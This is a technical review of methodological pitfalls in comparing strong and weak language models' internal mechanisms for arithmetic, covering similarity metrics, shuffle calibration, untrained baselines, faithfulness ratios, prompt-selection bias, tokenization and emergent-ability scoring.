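Suppose that the two sets of vectors are independent and that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing *X*ᵀ*Y* by *n* − 1 gives the cross-covariance, a table of *d*ₓ·*d*ᵧ numbers, each of which measures how one coordinate of *X* varies with one coordinate of *Y*. The true value of each number is zero. With a finite set of prompts, each estimate misses zero by a little, and the expected square of the miss is 1/(*n* − 1). CKA squares the entries before adding them up, so positive and negative misses do not cancel. The expected total is

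*d*ₓ·*d*ᵧ / (*n* − 1).

For mKNN, each of the *k* neighbours in one model has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being among the *k* neighbours in the other by chance. The expected chance score is therefore *k*/(*n* − 1), which does not depend on the width of either model. With 500 prompts and *k* = 10, it is about 0.02.

The CKA formula also has a denominator, which grows with width too, but more slowly. If both models have width *d* and their vectors vary equally in all directions, the score for unrelated models is about

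CKA ≈ (*d*/(*n* − 1)) / (1 + *d*/(*n* − 1)).

The addition study did not use CKA, but its datasets of 500 prompts each and the widths of its two models provide realistic numbers for an example. At GPT-2 XL's width of 1,600, *d*/(*n* − 1) is 3.2 and two unrelated models would have a CKA score of about 0.76. At GPT-NeoX-20B's width of 6,144, the ratio is 12.3 and the score would be about 0.92. An unrelated pair with one model of each width would score about 0.84. A researcher could easily mistake these scores for evidence that large models agree with each other more than small ones do. Reducing the wider pair's score to 0.05 would take about 117,000 prompts.

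Width also inflates CKA when the models do share signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of prompts and amount of shared signal, the score approaches 1 as the models get wider.

Real activations are less extreme than this example because most of their variance lies in a limited number of directions. The chance score therefore depends on the effective dimension, which we can define as the square of the summed variances along these directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. A model with 6,144 coordinates but an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance score of about 0.09, so 0.76 and 0.92 are closer to upper limits than to typical values. The effect still occurs in real networks. When Gröger and colleagues compared image models from two families on the same 1,024 images, the score a pair could reach by chance rose with the pair's combined width, with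 a correlation of 0.88.

### The best match among many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so they often calculate the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX-20B have 48 × 44 = 2,112 pairs, while two six-layer models have only 36. Even if every score were due to chance, the highest of 2,112 would tend to exceed the highest of 36. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 36 would lie about 2.1 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 2,112 nearly 3.5.

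Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so there are fewer independent comparisons than pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues give an upper bound that holds despite this. With *M* pairs of layers, the expected maximum chance score exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log *M*), where σ describes the spread of the chance scores. They also simulated pairs of unrelated models, and the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with 2. Deep models also tend to be wide, which raises all the scores from which the researcher picks the highest.

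### Calibration by shuffling

The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose works for any similarity score and does not require a formula for its chance level.

1. Calculate the score that the study will report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the prompts in one model, using the same shuffle in all its layers, and calculate the score again. The first prompt in one model now lines up with, say, the 317th in the other. The vectors themselves stay the same, and so do the models' width and depth.
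3. Repeat the second step *K* times, for example 200.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and choose a threshold τ near the top. For a 5% significance level and *K* = 200, τ is the 191st of the 201 values.
5. Rescale the real score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), and set it to zero if the result is negative.

Suppose a narrow pair scores 0.80 with a threshold of 0.77, and a wide pair scores 0.94 with a threshold of 0.93. The calibrated scores are 0.13 and 0.14, so nearly all of the apparent difference is due to chance. The shuffled runs need to include the search for the best pair of layers, because in the simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores to deeper models.

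Shuffling tests a score against the possibility that two models have nothing in common. Models that read the same text can pass this test easily, since both may respond to differences in the length and wording of the prompts. That similarity is real and survives calibration, but it has little to do with addition. Shuffling also assumes that the prompts are interchangeable. Sums that share an operand form groups, and Gröger and colleagues note that the shuffles must then preserve the grouping.

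### What was left of a convergence result

Calibration matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that the representations of neural networks converge as the networks become more capable, even if one network processes images and the other text. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of image models.

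Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 1,024 images with matching texts, using 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. For each score, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
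| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both CKA and mKNN, but for CKA the link between similarity and capability mostly disappeared. The second row suggests why correcting for width alone is not enough. The version of CKA in that row already allows for small samples, and its remaining trend probably came from picking the best of many layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge locally, on which inputs are neighbours, but not in their overall geometry.

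A September 2026 follow-up by You, Jang and colleagues, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that this conclusion is confounded because CKA and mKNN differ in two ways. CKA compares all pairs of inputs, while mKNN compares only close ones. CKA also depends on the numerical distances or similarities between inputs, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are neighbors. Either difference could explain the result.

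To separate them, You and colleagues built a global score that ignores distances. They connected all 1,024 samples in each model by the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and its correlation with mKNN across the 204 pairs was 0.97. They then added a requirement that distances match, giving each shared link a weight of

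exp(−|log *D*ₓ − log *D*ᵧ| / *t*)

where *D*ₓ and *D*ᵧ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models and *t* is the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.91 at *t* = 1 but only 0.39 at *t* = 0.1. At *t* = 0.1, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score 35%. Some decline is inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. The more informative result is that the trend with capability also flattened at both scales. More capable models therefore agree more about which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and there is much weaker evidence that they agree about distances.

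For strong-and-weak pairs, calibrated mKNN or the spanning-tree score is a safer choice than raw CKA. Neither removes confounding by training data or architecture.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Research comparing brains with language models offers a way to control for similarities that training did not produce. In a typical study, people read or listen to a text while a scanner records their brain activity. The researcher gives the same text to a language model and fits a regression that predicts the recordings from the model's vectors. A better fit on unseen text is supposed to show that the model processes language more like a human does. Several groups found that larger models fit better.

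A larger model also gives the regression more predictors. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested how much of the benefit comes from these extra predictors. They first confirmed that the fit rose significantly with model size on three of five datasets, using 25 trained models from five families with vectors of 768 to 9,216 numbers. They then took vectors from four depths of the Pythia models, both before any training and after all 143,000 steps. An untrained Pythia model has the same architecture and width as its trained version, but its parameters are random.

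Larger untrained models also fitted the human data better, at all four depths for four of the five datasets. To isolate the contribution of training, Lin and colleagues subtracted each untrained model's score from that of its trained version. This contribution fell significantly with size in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and depth. On three datasets, it dropped to zero at a few billion parameters. A ceiling effect could have caused this pattern, because a score near its maximum has little room to improve. On the two datasets with a known ceiling, they found that nearly all the scores were below it.

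An untrained network can help with prediction because it mixes each word with the words before it. Its vectors carry traces of recent words and of position in the text, which a regression can use. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Feghhi and colleagues in which sentence length and position accounted for most of the predictive power of an untrained GPT-2 XL on one of these datasets.

Studies disagree about whether larger language models align better with the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that alignment tends to increase with model size and performance. The main challenge to that view comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that the benefit of scale reversed under their control. AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for width by selecting the same number of units from every model, and found no trend with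 size.

The same baseline would be useful in interpretability. If a strong model has an internal pattern that a weak one lacks, researchers can check whether an untrained copy of the strong model has it too. Subtracting the untrained copy's score doesn't correct for differences in training data. It can also hide something that training did produce, if the untrained copy happens to predict the same thing in a different way.

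### Probes on wide activations

Linear probes have the same problem because they are also regressions on a model's vectors. A probe has one weight per coordinate, so it would have 1,600 weights on GPT-2 XL and 6,144 on GPT-NeoX-20B. With 500 training prompts, either probe could in general fit any set of labels perfectly, even random numbers. A probe with only 100 weights would still explain about 20% of the variance in random labels on those training prompts.

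Testing the probe on new prompts exposes this kind of overfitting, and shuffling the labels shows how large it is. But Lin and colleagues tested their regressions on new data, and the wider untrained models still did better. A larger collection of random features is more likely to contain some that really help predict the target, so good accuracy on new prompts does not rule out an advantage from width.

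Running the same probe on an untrained copy of each model measures this advantage directly. The probe can do well on arithmetic prompts even in the untrained copy. Each token starts with its own random vector, so a probe at the position of 306 can learn to recognise 306 without the model having learned anything. Even random attention carries a trace of that vector to later positions. Finding the first operand at the last position of a trained model is therefore interesting only to the extent that the probe is more accurate there than on the untrained copy.

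A researcher can also give both probes the same number of inputs, for example by reducing each model's vectors to 500 dimensions. This makes the probes equally flexible but may discard more useful information from one model than the other. Repeating the comparison with several numbers of dimensions is therefore worthwhile.

### Faithfulness in a model that fails

A model's proficiency also affects the measuring tools. Accuracy can hardly fall in a model that already fails the task, so researchers prefer scores that can change even when the top answer stays wrong. Many of these scores divide by the model's performance on the task.

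Faithfulness is the most common example. Take a clean prompt, "78 + 62 =", and a corrupted one, "78 − 62 =". Let *m* be the model's score for the token 140 minus its score for the token 16. The researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. For a single pair of prompts, the formula used by Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, is

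faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)).

It equals 1 if the circuit alone gives the same *m* as the full model on the clean prompt, and 0 if the circuit does no better than the corrupted run.

A model that is good at arithmetic might have *m* = 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6.0. A weak model hardly distinguishes the two answers, so it might have 0.1 and −0.1, a gap of 0.2. If the circuit misses the full model's *m* by 0.1 in both cases, faithfulness changes by less than 2% in the strong model and by 50% in the weak one. If the weak model favours the wrong answer on both prompts, the gap can be negative, and a circuit that moves the output towards the right answer then gets a lower faithfulness score.

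Averaging the ratios from separate prompts makes the problem worse. For example, a circuit might recover 5.4 of a gap of 6.0 on one prompt, and 1.0 on another where the gap is only 0.2. The ratios are 0.9 and 5.0, which average 2.95. Dividing the total recovered, 6.4, by the total gap, 6.2, gives 1.03. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends dividing the totals, and attributes extreme values on prompts with small gaps to the metric rather than to major defects in the circuit. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models compute and check arithmetic, averages the ratios. It adds connections to a circuit until the average is between 99% and 101%, but one prompt at 0% and another at 200% would also meet that condition.

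Adding up across prompts before dividing reduces the influence of any single prompt, but it does not help if nearly all of a weak model's gaps are small, because the total gap is then small too. Random errors would partly cancel in the total, but an error in the same direction on every prompt would not.

Setting limits on the score also has a drawback. *Query Circuits* (2025) divides the size of the circuit's error by the size of the gap, caps the result at 1 and subtracts it from 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, the strong model's circuit would get 0.98 and the weak model's 0.50. This score keeps extreme values from dominating the average, but it makes the weak model's circuit look less faithful, even though both circuits made the same error.

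*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares a pre-trained model that does badly on its tasks with a fine-tuned version. It uses a similar formula, which divides the error by the full model's performance. If performance means accuracy, an error of one percentage point gives 80% faithfulness for a circuit that is right 4% of the time in a model that is right 5% of the time, but 99% for a circuit at 89% in a model at 90%.

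Even a reliable faithfulness score gives little information about proficiency, because a circuit can faithfully reproduce wrong answers. Kisako and colleagues extracted circuits for several tasks, keeping the 2.5% of connections with the strongest estimated effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for short arithmetic expressions had a faithfulness of 0.58, although the model got 96% of them right. The circuit for a set of mathematical word problems had a faithfulness of 0.92, but the model got only 11.4% of those right. Kisako and colleagues warn that small gaps can amplify scores, and advise readers to look at the absolute values as well. Small gaps may also have inflated the 0.92 score, but the ratios alone don't show whether they did.

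Keeping a fixed share of connections also ties circuit size to model size, since 2.5% of a large model's connections is a bigger circuit than 2.5% of a small model's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes rather than relying on one cut-off. It also separates finding parts that help performance from finding parts that reproduce the model's behaviour, good or bad, because a single score can blur these two aims.

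*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) avoids dividing by the gap. It gives the model and the circuit the same list of possible answers and records how often they choose the same one, separating prompts the model gets right from prompts it gets wrong. A circuit that captures only successful behaviour should do well on the first group and badly on the second. For a weak model, though, the first group may be tiny. At 5% accuracy, it would contain only 25 of 500 prompts. Also, if the model gives its top answers nearly equal scores, a very small error is enough to change the circuit's choice.

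### Relative changes in probability

Patching involves the same kind of division when researchers express its effect as a relative change. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, ran a model on two questions with different operands and copied one module's output from the first run into the second. Let *r* be the answer to the first question and *r*′ the answer to the second. *P* is the probability of an answer in the second run before the change, and *P*\* its probability afterwards. They defined the indirect effect of the module as

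IE = ½ [ (*P*\*(*r*) − *P*(*r*)) / *P*(*r*) + (*P*(*r*′) − *P*\*(*r*′)) / *P*\*(*r*′) ].

The measure is large if the copied output makes *r* much more likely and *r*′ much less likely. Both terms measure relative change, so the result depends on the starting probabilities. In the following invented example, patching moves one percentage point of probability from *r*′ to *r* in each model.

| Model | *P*(*r*), before → after | *P*(*r*′), before → after | First term | Second term | Indirect effect |
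|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.001 → 0.011 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 10 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| Weak | 0.010 → 0.020 | 0.020 → 0.010 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The strong model's module appears to matter five times as much as the weak model's because the strong model was confident and gave *r* a very low probability to begin with. With other starting probabilities, the weak model's module can appear to matter more. If the weak model had started with probabilities of 0.010 for *r* and 0.011 for *r*′, the same shift would reduce *r*′ to 0.001, and the indirect effect would be 5.5.

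Stolfo and colleagues repeated their measurements with differences in log probability and reached the same conclusions. This supports their comparisons of modules within a model, which were the measure's main purpose. In comparisons between models, logarithms reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Averaging the two changes in log probability gives 1.2 for the strong model in the table and 0.7 for the weak one. This average equals half the change in the difference between the two answers' scores, so it no longer depends on the probability of other tokens. But some models generally produce larger score differences than others, and dividing by a model's typical difference would again mean dividing by a small number when the model is weak.

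Stolfo and colleagues also calculate a group of modules' share of the total effect. They add up log(IE + 1) over the MLPs in the group and divide by the same sum over all MLPs. A share is easier to compare between models than a raw effect, but it still depends on the overall scale of the effects. If a model has two MLPs with effects of 5 and 1, the first has 72% of the total. If both effects are ten times smaller, at 0.5 and 0.1, its share rises to 81%, although the ratio between them is the same.

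## How the choice of prompts and scoring changes the comparison

Before taking any measurements, a researcher has to choose the prompts and decide what counts as a correct answer. In many studies, researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, because they want to find the parts of the model that produce correct answers. A wrong answer may come from a guess or from some process that doesn't involve those parts, so including such prompts would dilute the effects of the relevant parts and might bring unrelated parts into the results.

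Filtering out the prompts a model gets wrong is reasonable when studying a single proficient model, because it discards few prompts. With a weak model, it can discard nearly all of them. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied how models balance parentheses, applied this filter before searching for circuits, but had to relax it for some combinations of model and sub-task because no counterfactual prompts (the altered versions used for patching) were left. Even when enough prompts remain, they are usually different for the strong and weak models.

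### How the filter changes the mix

In a hypothetical test, two models of equal depth are given 100 easy and 100 hard sums. The strong model's answer settles at layer 33 for easy sums and layer 40 for hard ones, a gap loosely based on GPT-NeoX-20B. The weak model's answer settles one layer later for both.

| Model | Easy sums kept | Hard sums kept | Share of hard sums | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
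| Strong | 97 | 79 | 45% | 36.1 |
| Weak | 40 | 2 | 5% | 34.3 |

The weak model is slower on both kinds of sum, but it looks almost two layers faster overall because nearly all the sums it got right were easy. The strong model's row uses GPT-NeoX-20B's actual accuracy on small and large sums. GPT-2 XL would have been an even worse choice for the comparison than the invented weak model, since it would have been left with eight easy sums and no hard ones.

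Whether an answer is correct depends on both the model's proficiency and the difficulty of the sum. Keeping only correct answers therefore creates a link between proficiency and difficulty that was absent from the full set, where both models received the same sums. Statisticians call this collider bias. A larger test doesn't reduce it, because the filter would keep the same proportions of easy and hard sums from 1,000 as from 100.

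### Correcting for the selection

The simplest remedy is to analyse only prompts that both models answer correctly. In the example, between 37 and 42 prompts would remain, nearly all of them easy. Comparing the models on these prompts can show whether they solve easy sums in the same way, but not why one of them fails at hard sums.

A researcher can also compare the models separately on easy and hard sums. This requires a definition of difficulty that does not depend on either model's answers, such as the number of digits or carries. This comparison would expose the false speed advantage in the table, but the weak model's average for hard sums would come from only two prompts. Those two are probably the easiest of the hard sums, or ones that the model memorised, so some selection remains within each group.

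Reweighting restores the original mix by weighting each surviving prompt in inverse proportion to its group's accuracy. Each of the weak model's easy sums would count 2.5 times and each hard sum 50 times. The two hard sums would then carry half the total weight, and the average over all 42 prompts would be about as precise as an average over eight equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't restore the hard sums if a model gets none of them right.

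The researcher can avoid selection altogether by running both models on all 200 sums, keeping the errors, and recording whether each answer was right. The measurement must then make sense for wrong answers too, for example by tracking when the model settles on its own final answer instead of when the correct one appears. An average over all prompts mixes successful and failed processing, so the researcher also needs to report the two separately. Errors can also be informative. *Failure by Interference* attributes errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. If this also happens in arithmetic, a weak model may contain a working mechanism even on the prompts that the usual filter removes.

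### Different sums, different circuits

The mix of prompts can also change which circuit a search finds, even within one model. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) investigated this in Gemma-2-2B in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*. They divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and put two solved examples of the same type before each problem. For each type, they patched one attention head at a time on 1,000 pairs of problems and measured how much this restored the answer to the clean problem.

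Different heads were influential for sums with operands of equal length, sums with one single-digit operand, and all other sums. The study did not patch MLPs, on the view that they mainly retrieve facts, so it left out the modules that Stolfo and colleagues had found to generate the result in arithmetic.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, returned to the same model and the same 64 types with a broader method. This time the circuits included MLPs, and Sun scored each of more than 79,000 connections by how much disabling it would change the model's output. Sun then ranked the connections for each type and treated two types as equivalent if their rankings correlated at 0.6 or above. This gave about five clusters, which depended mostly on how the lengths of the two operands compared. For instance, sums with a longer first operand formed a different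 cluster from sums with a longer second one. But the number of clusters depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, all 64 types formed a single cluster, and close to 1, nearly every type formed its own.

Accuracy changed along with the circuits. Gemma-2-2B got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% in the reverse order. It got 67% right with two six-digit numbers and 22% when the second had seven digits. Sun sees a potential causal link between unstable circuits and these failures. But the lengths of the operands could affect both the circuits and accuracy. The measure also adds up effects over every token of the answer, so longer answers bring in more of the later digits.

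A study that keeps only the prompts a model answers correctly would keep 95% of sums of two one-digit numbers for Gemma-2-2B, but only 22% of sums of two eight-digit numbers. It would probably keep even fewer long sums for a weaker model, and the circuit it finds in that model could look different just because the prompts differ.

However, different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) held the task fixed and varied only how common its tokens were in the training data. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but connections specific to one token-frequency band also helped on the others.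 In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits that worked equally well. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them. Sun's study did not test whether the circuit for one type of sum works on another, so it remains unclear whether Gemma-2-2B adds in five different ways. The same check would help in comparing strong and weak models, because the mix of prompts is less of a concern if a model's circuit for easy sums also works on its hard ones.

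Extracting a separate circuit for each prompt makes the effect of the mix of prompts easier to see. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for six tasks, including addition, and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. If both models use a component on every hard sum and no easy one, a 40% threshold would include it in the strong model's circuit in the example above, where 45% of the sums are hard, but exclude it from the weak model's, where 5% are.

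### One token or three digits

Llama 3 represents 226 as one token, while Gemma 2 splits it into three, one per digit. After "112 + 114 =", Llama 3 has to work out all three digits in a single pass through its layers. Gemma 2 only has to produce the first digit and can work out the others in later passes. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) call these "fundamentally different arithmetic tasks" in *Modular Arithmetic*.

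They looked for MLP neurons that respond to the digits in one position, and tested them by patching. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which both use whole-number tokens, they found separate groups for units, tens and hundreds. For example, patching the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced the predicted answer for 51% of pairs with the units group, 33% with the tens group and 68.5% with the hundreds group. At the same point in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B had a large hundreds group, a tens group that mostly disappeared after a few layers, and no units group. Yet it got 98.5% of the additions right, about as many as OLMo 2 (99%), so lacking a units group at that point doesn't indicate that a model is bad at addition.

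These figures also come from a selected set of prompts. Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without carries, which make up about a third of all sums of two three-digit numbers with a three-digit result. A model that is highly accurate on these may be less accurate on sums with carries.

Ordinary language models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so they can't show whether input or output tokenization matters. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the two by training small four-layer models from scratch on three-digit addition. They wrote the numbers with the units first, so that a model never needs a later digit to work out the current one. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints for each combination of input and output tokenizer, and the digits of the result that a linear probe could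 read at "=" by the last layer.

| Input | Output | Accuracy | Readable digits of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 0.986 | Units |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 0.989 | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 0.853 | All three, units less clearly |

The probe results divide cleanly by output format. Models that wrote digits also learned faster and more reliably across random seeds. The best checkpoints' accuracy divides less cleanly by output format, because the two mixed designs did equally well, and among the models that wrote whole numbers, accuracy differed by almost 14 points depending on the input format.

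With numbers in the usual order, a carry from the tens can change the hundreds digit, so a model needs some information about later digits before it writes the first. In that order, the probe's accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in the model that read and wrote digits, and from 0.12 to 0.69 in the model that read whole numbers and wrote digits. A probe's results at "=" therefore depend on both what the model has to write next and how well it adds.

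Few papers take this into account. The same authors surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different schemes without saying so. An experiment on six-digit addition in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows what such comparisons can miss. A model that split numbers into three-digit chunks learned to represent their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, but one that stored most numbers whole did not.

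Restricting a study to single-token answers removes the tokenization difference only if both models encode the same numbers as single tokens. This worked for GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL with numbers up to 520. For a model that writes each digit separately, the only single-token answers are 0 to 9, which leaves 55 possible additions of two non-negative integers, and a model could easily memorise them all. Scoring only the first digit of longer answers allows larger sums, but a rough estimate is often enough to get that digit right, and the score isn't fairly comparable with another model's whole-number accuracy.

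Sun notes that almost all research in mechanistic interpretability uses single-token answers, and proposes measuring an intervention's effect on each token of a longer answer and adding up the results. To score the third digit of a number, for example, the method gives the model the correct first two digits, whatever the model would have written. This lets researchers include longer answers, but it tests a weak model on correct partial answers that it would rarely produce by itself.

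### The format of the prompt

The same model can do well on one test and poorly on another. GPT-NeoX-20B got 79% of large additions right in a study by Baeumel and colleagues, but only 9.9% of three-digit additions in a test by its developers, Black and colleagues. On smaller numbers, it got 97% and 57% right, respectively. Neither test included solved examples. The tests used different number ranges as well as different prompts, so the gap does not measure the effect of wording alone. Still, someone who relied on the developers' three-digit test might well have chosen GPT-NeoX-20B as the weak model of a pair.

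Punctuation can affect performance too. Sun found that adding parentheses to logical expressions made up only of "not", "True" and "False" lowered the performance of the small model phi-1.5 by 40%, although the parentheses never changed the answer. In arithmetic, punctuation can change how a model's tokenizer splits a number. A tokenizer that takes three digits at a time from the left splits 12345 into 123 and 45, and 6789 into 678 and 9, so the chunks don't line up by place value. Writing the numbers as 12,345 and 6,789 makes them line up. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which such commas improved integer arithmetic by up to 20%.

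Solved examples in a prompt show a model what kind of answer to give, but they also test its ability to learn from examples. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a conclusion by Lu and colleagues that the abilities that seem to appear in large models result from this skill combined with memory and linguistic knowledge. A larger model may therefore outperform a smaller one because it makes better use of the examples. Testing both models with and without examples would show how much of the gap depends on them.

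Sometimes a model scores low only because it hasn't learned the answer format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, partly reset the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most of the resulting models scored close to 0%, although random guessing gives 25%. These models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so their scores don't measure how much they knew.

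### All-or-nothing scoring

Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model always gets the units and tens digits of a sum right but never the hundreds, it scores zero, about the same as a model that writes random digits. A researcher who classed both as unable to add would have no reason to look for the mechanism that produces the first model's correct digits.

The same problem is central to a debate about emergent abilities, which are abilities that seem to appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come mainly from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer has *L* tokens, then

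accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the probability *p* of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models get larger. On five-token answers, accuracy (*p*⁵) then rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The accuracy formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not true.

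"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on the choice of score, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump with model size, but the number of edits needed to correct the same answers fell steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest models were more accurate than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities involved one of two all-or-nothing scores.

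The formula cannot explain the gap between GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL, because their answers were single tokens and *L* was 1. But accuracy still has a threshold, because the correct token has to outrank every other token. The correct answer could climb from thousandth place to second without raising accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this kind of score as the probability that a continuous quantity *Z* exceeds a threshold τ. A model can also score zero on a limited number of test questions even if its true accuracy is above zero. If GPT-2 XL's 0.00 on large sums means that it got none of the 500 right, its true accuracy could still be around 0.6%, three times the rate of random guessing among the integers up to 520.

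Graded scores avoid some of these problems. If the answer is a single token, a researcher can use the probability or rank of that token. For models that write numbers one digit at a time, the researcher can count correct digits. Comparing this count across tokenizers requires scoring the written number rather than its tokens, because a model that writes 226 as one token can only get that token right or wrong.

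Several later studies dispute that better scoring makes the jumps disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that training checkpoints improved abruptly on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test, once language-modelling loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the cut-off Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence on BIG-Bench can miss a jump. For example, four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

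Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, tested them on 40-digit sums, and repeated this with hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing one. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size, but performance could jump within a single series of models when one size landed in the failing group and the next in the successful one. The split remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. One bad digit can still ruin this score, but they also found two groups on MMLU using the model's loss. If a large and a small model are each trained only once, the difference in their proficiency may therefore be partly due to luck.

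## Arithmetic mechanisms across separately trained models

A model that adds much worse than another may compute sums differently, or it may run much the same procedure less reliably. A search for something that only the stronger model has can succeed only if the procedures differ. If they are the same, the researcher has to measure how strongly and precisely each part works. Several groups have analysed arithmetic in three or more separately trained models. They found similar mechanisms in some models whose accuracy differed widely, and also found that some almost equally accurate models used different mechanisms.

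### Many small rules that add up

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts are bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations, with operands up to 300 and answers that fit into one token. The paper describes Llama3-8B in detail and repeats the main experiments on the other three models.

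Activation patching showed that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B copy the operands and the operator to the last position. Three of these heads are used for all four operations, and each attends to only one token, either the first operand, the operator or the second operand. The MLPs in the upper half then produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

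To test this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over all arithmetic prompts. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. The underlying measure divides the correct answer's score by the highest score of any token, so a circuit that always ranked the correct answer a close second would also have high faithfulness. The 0.96 average therefore does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of problems right.

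An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each has an activation *h*, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector *v*, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to *h*. If *u*ₜ is the column of the output matrix for token *t*, and we leave out rescaling, the neuron directly contributes

*h* · (*v* · *u*ₜ)

to the score of that token. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation across the upper 16 layers.

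Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns, which the paper calls heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular digit in the result, to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, or to two equal operands.

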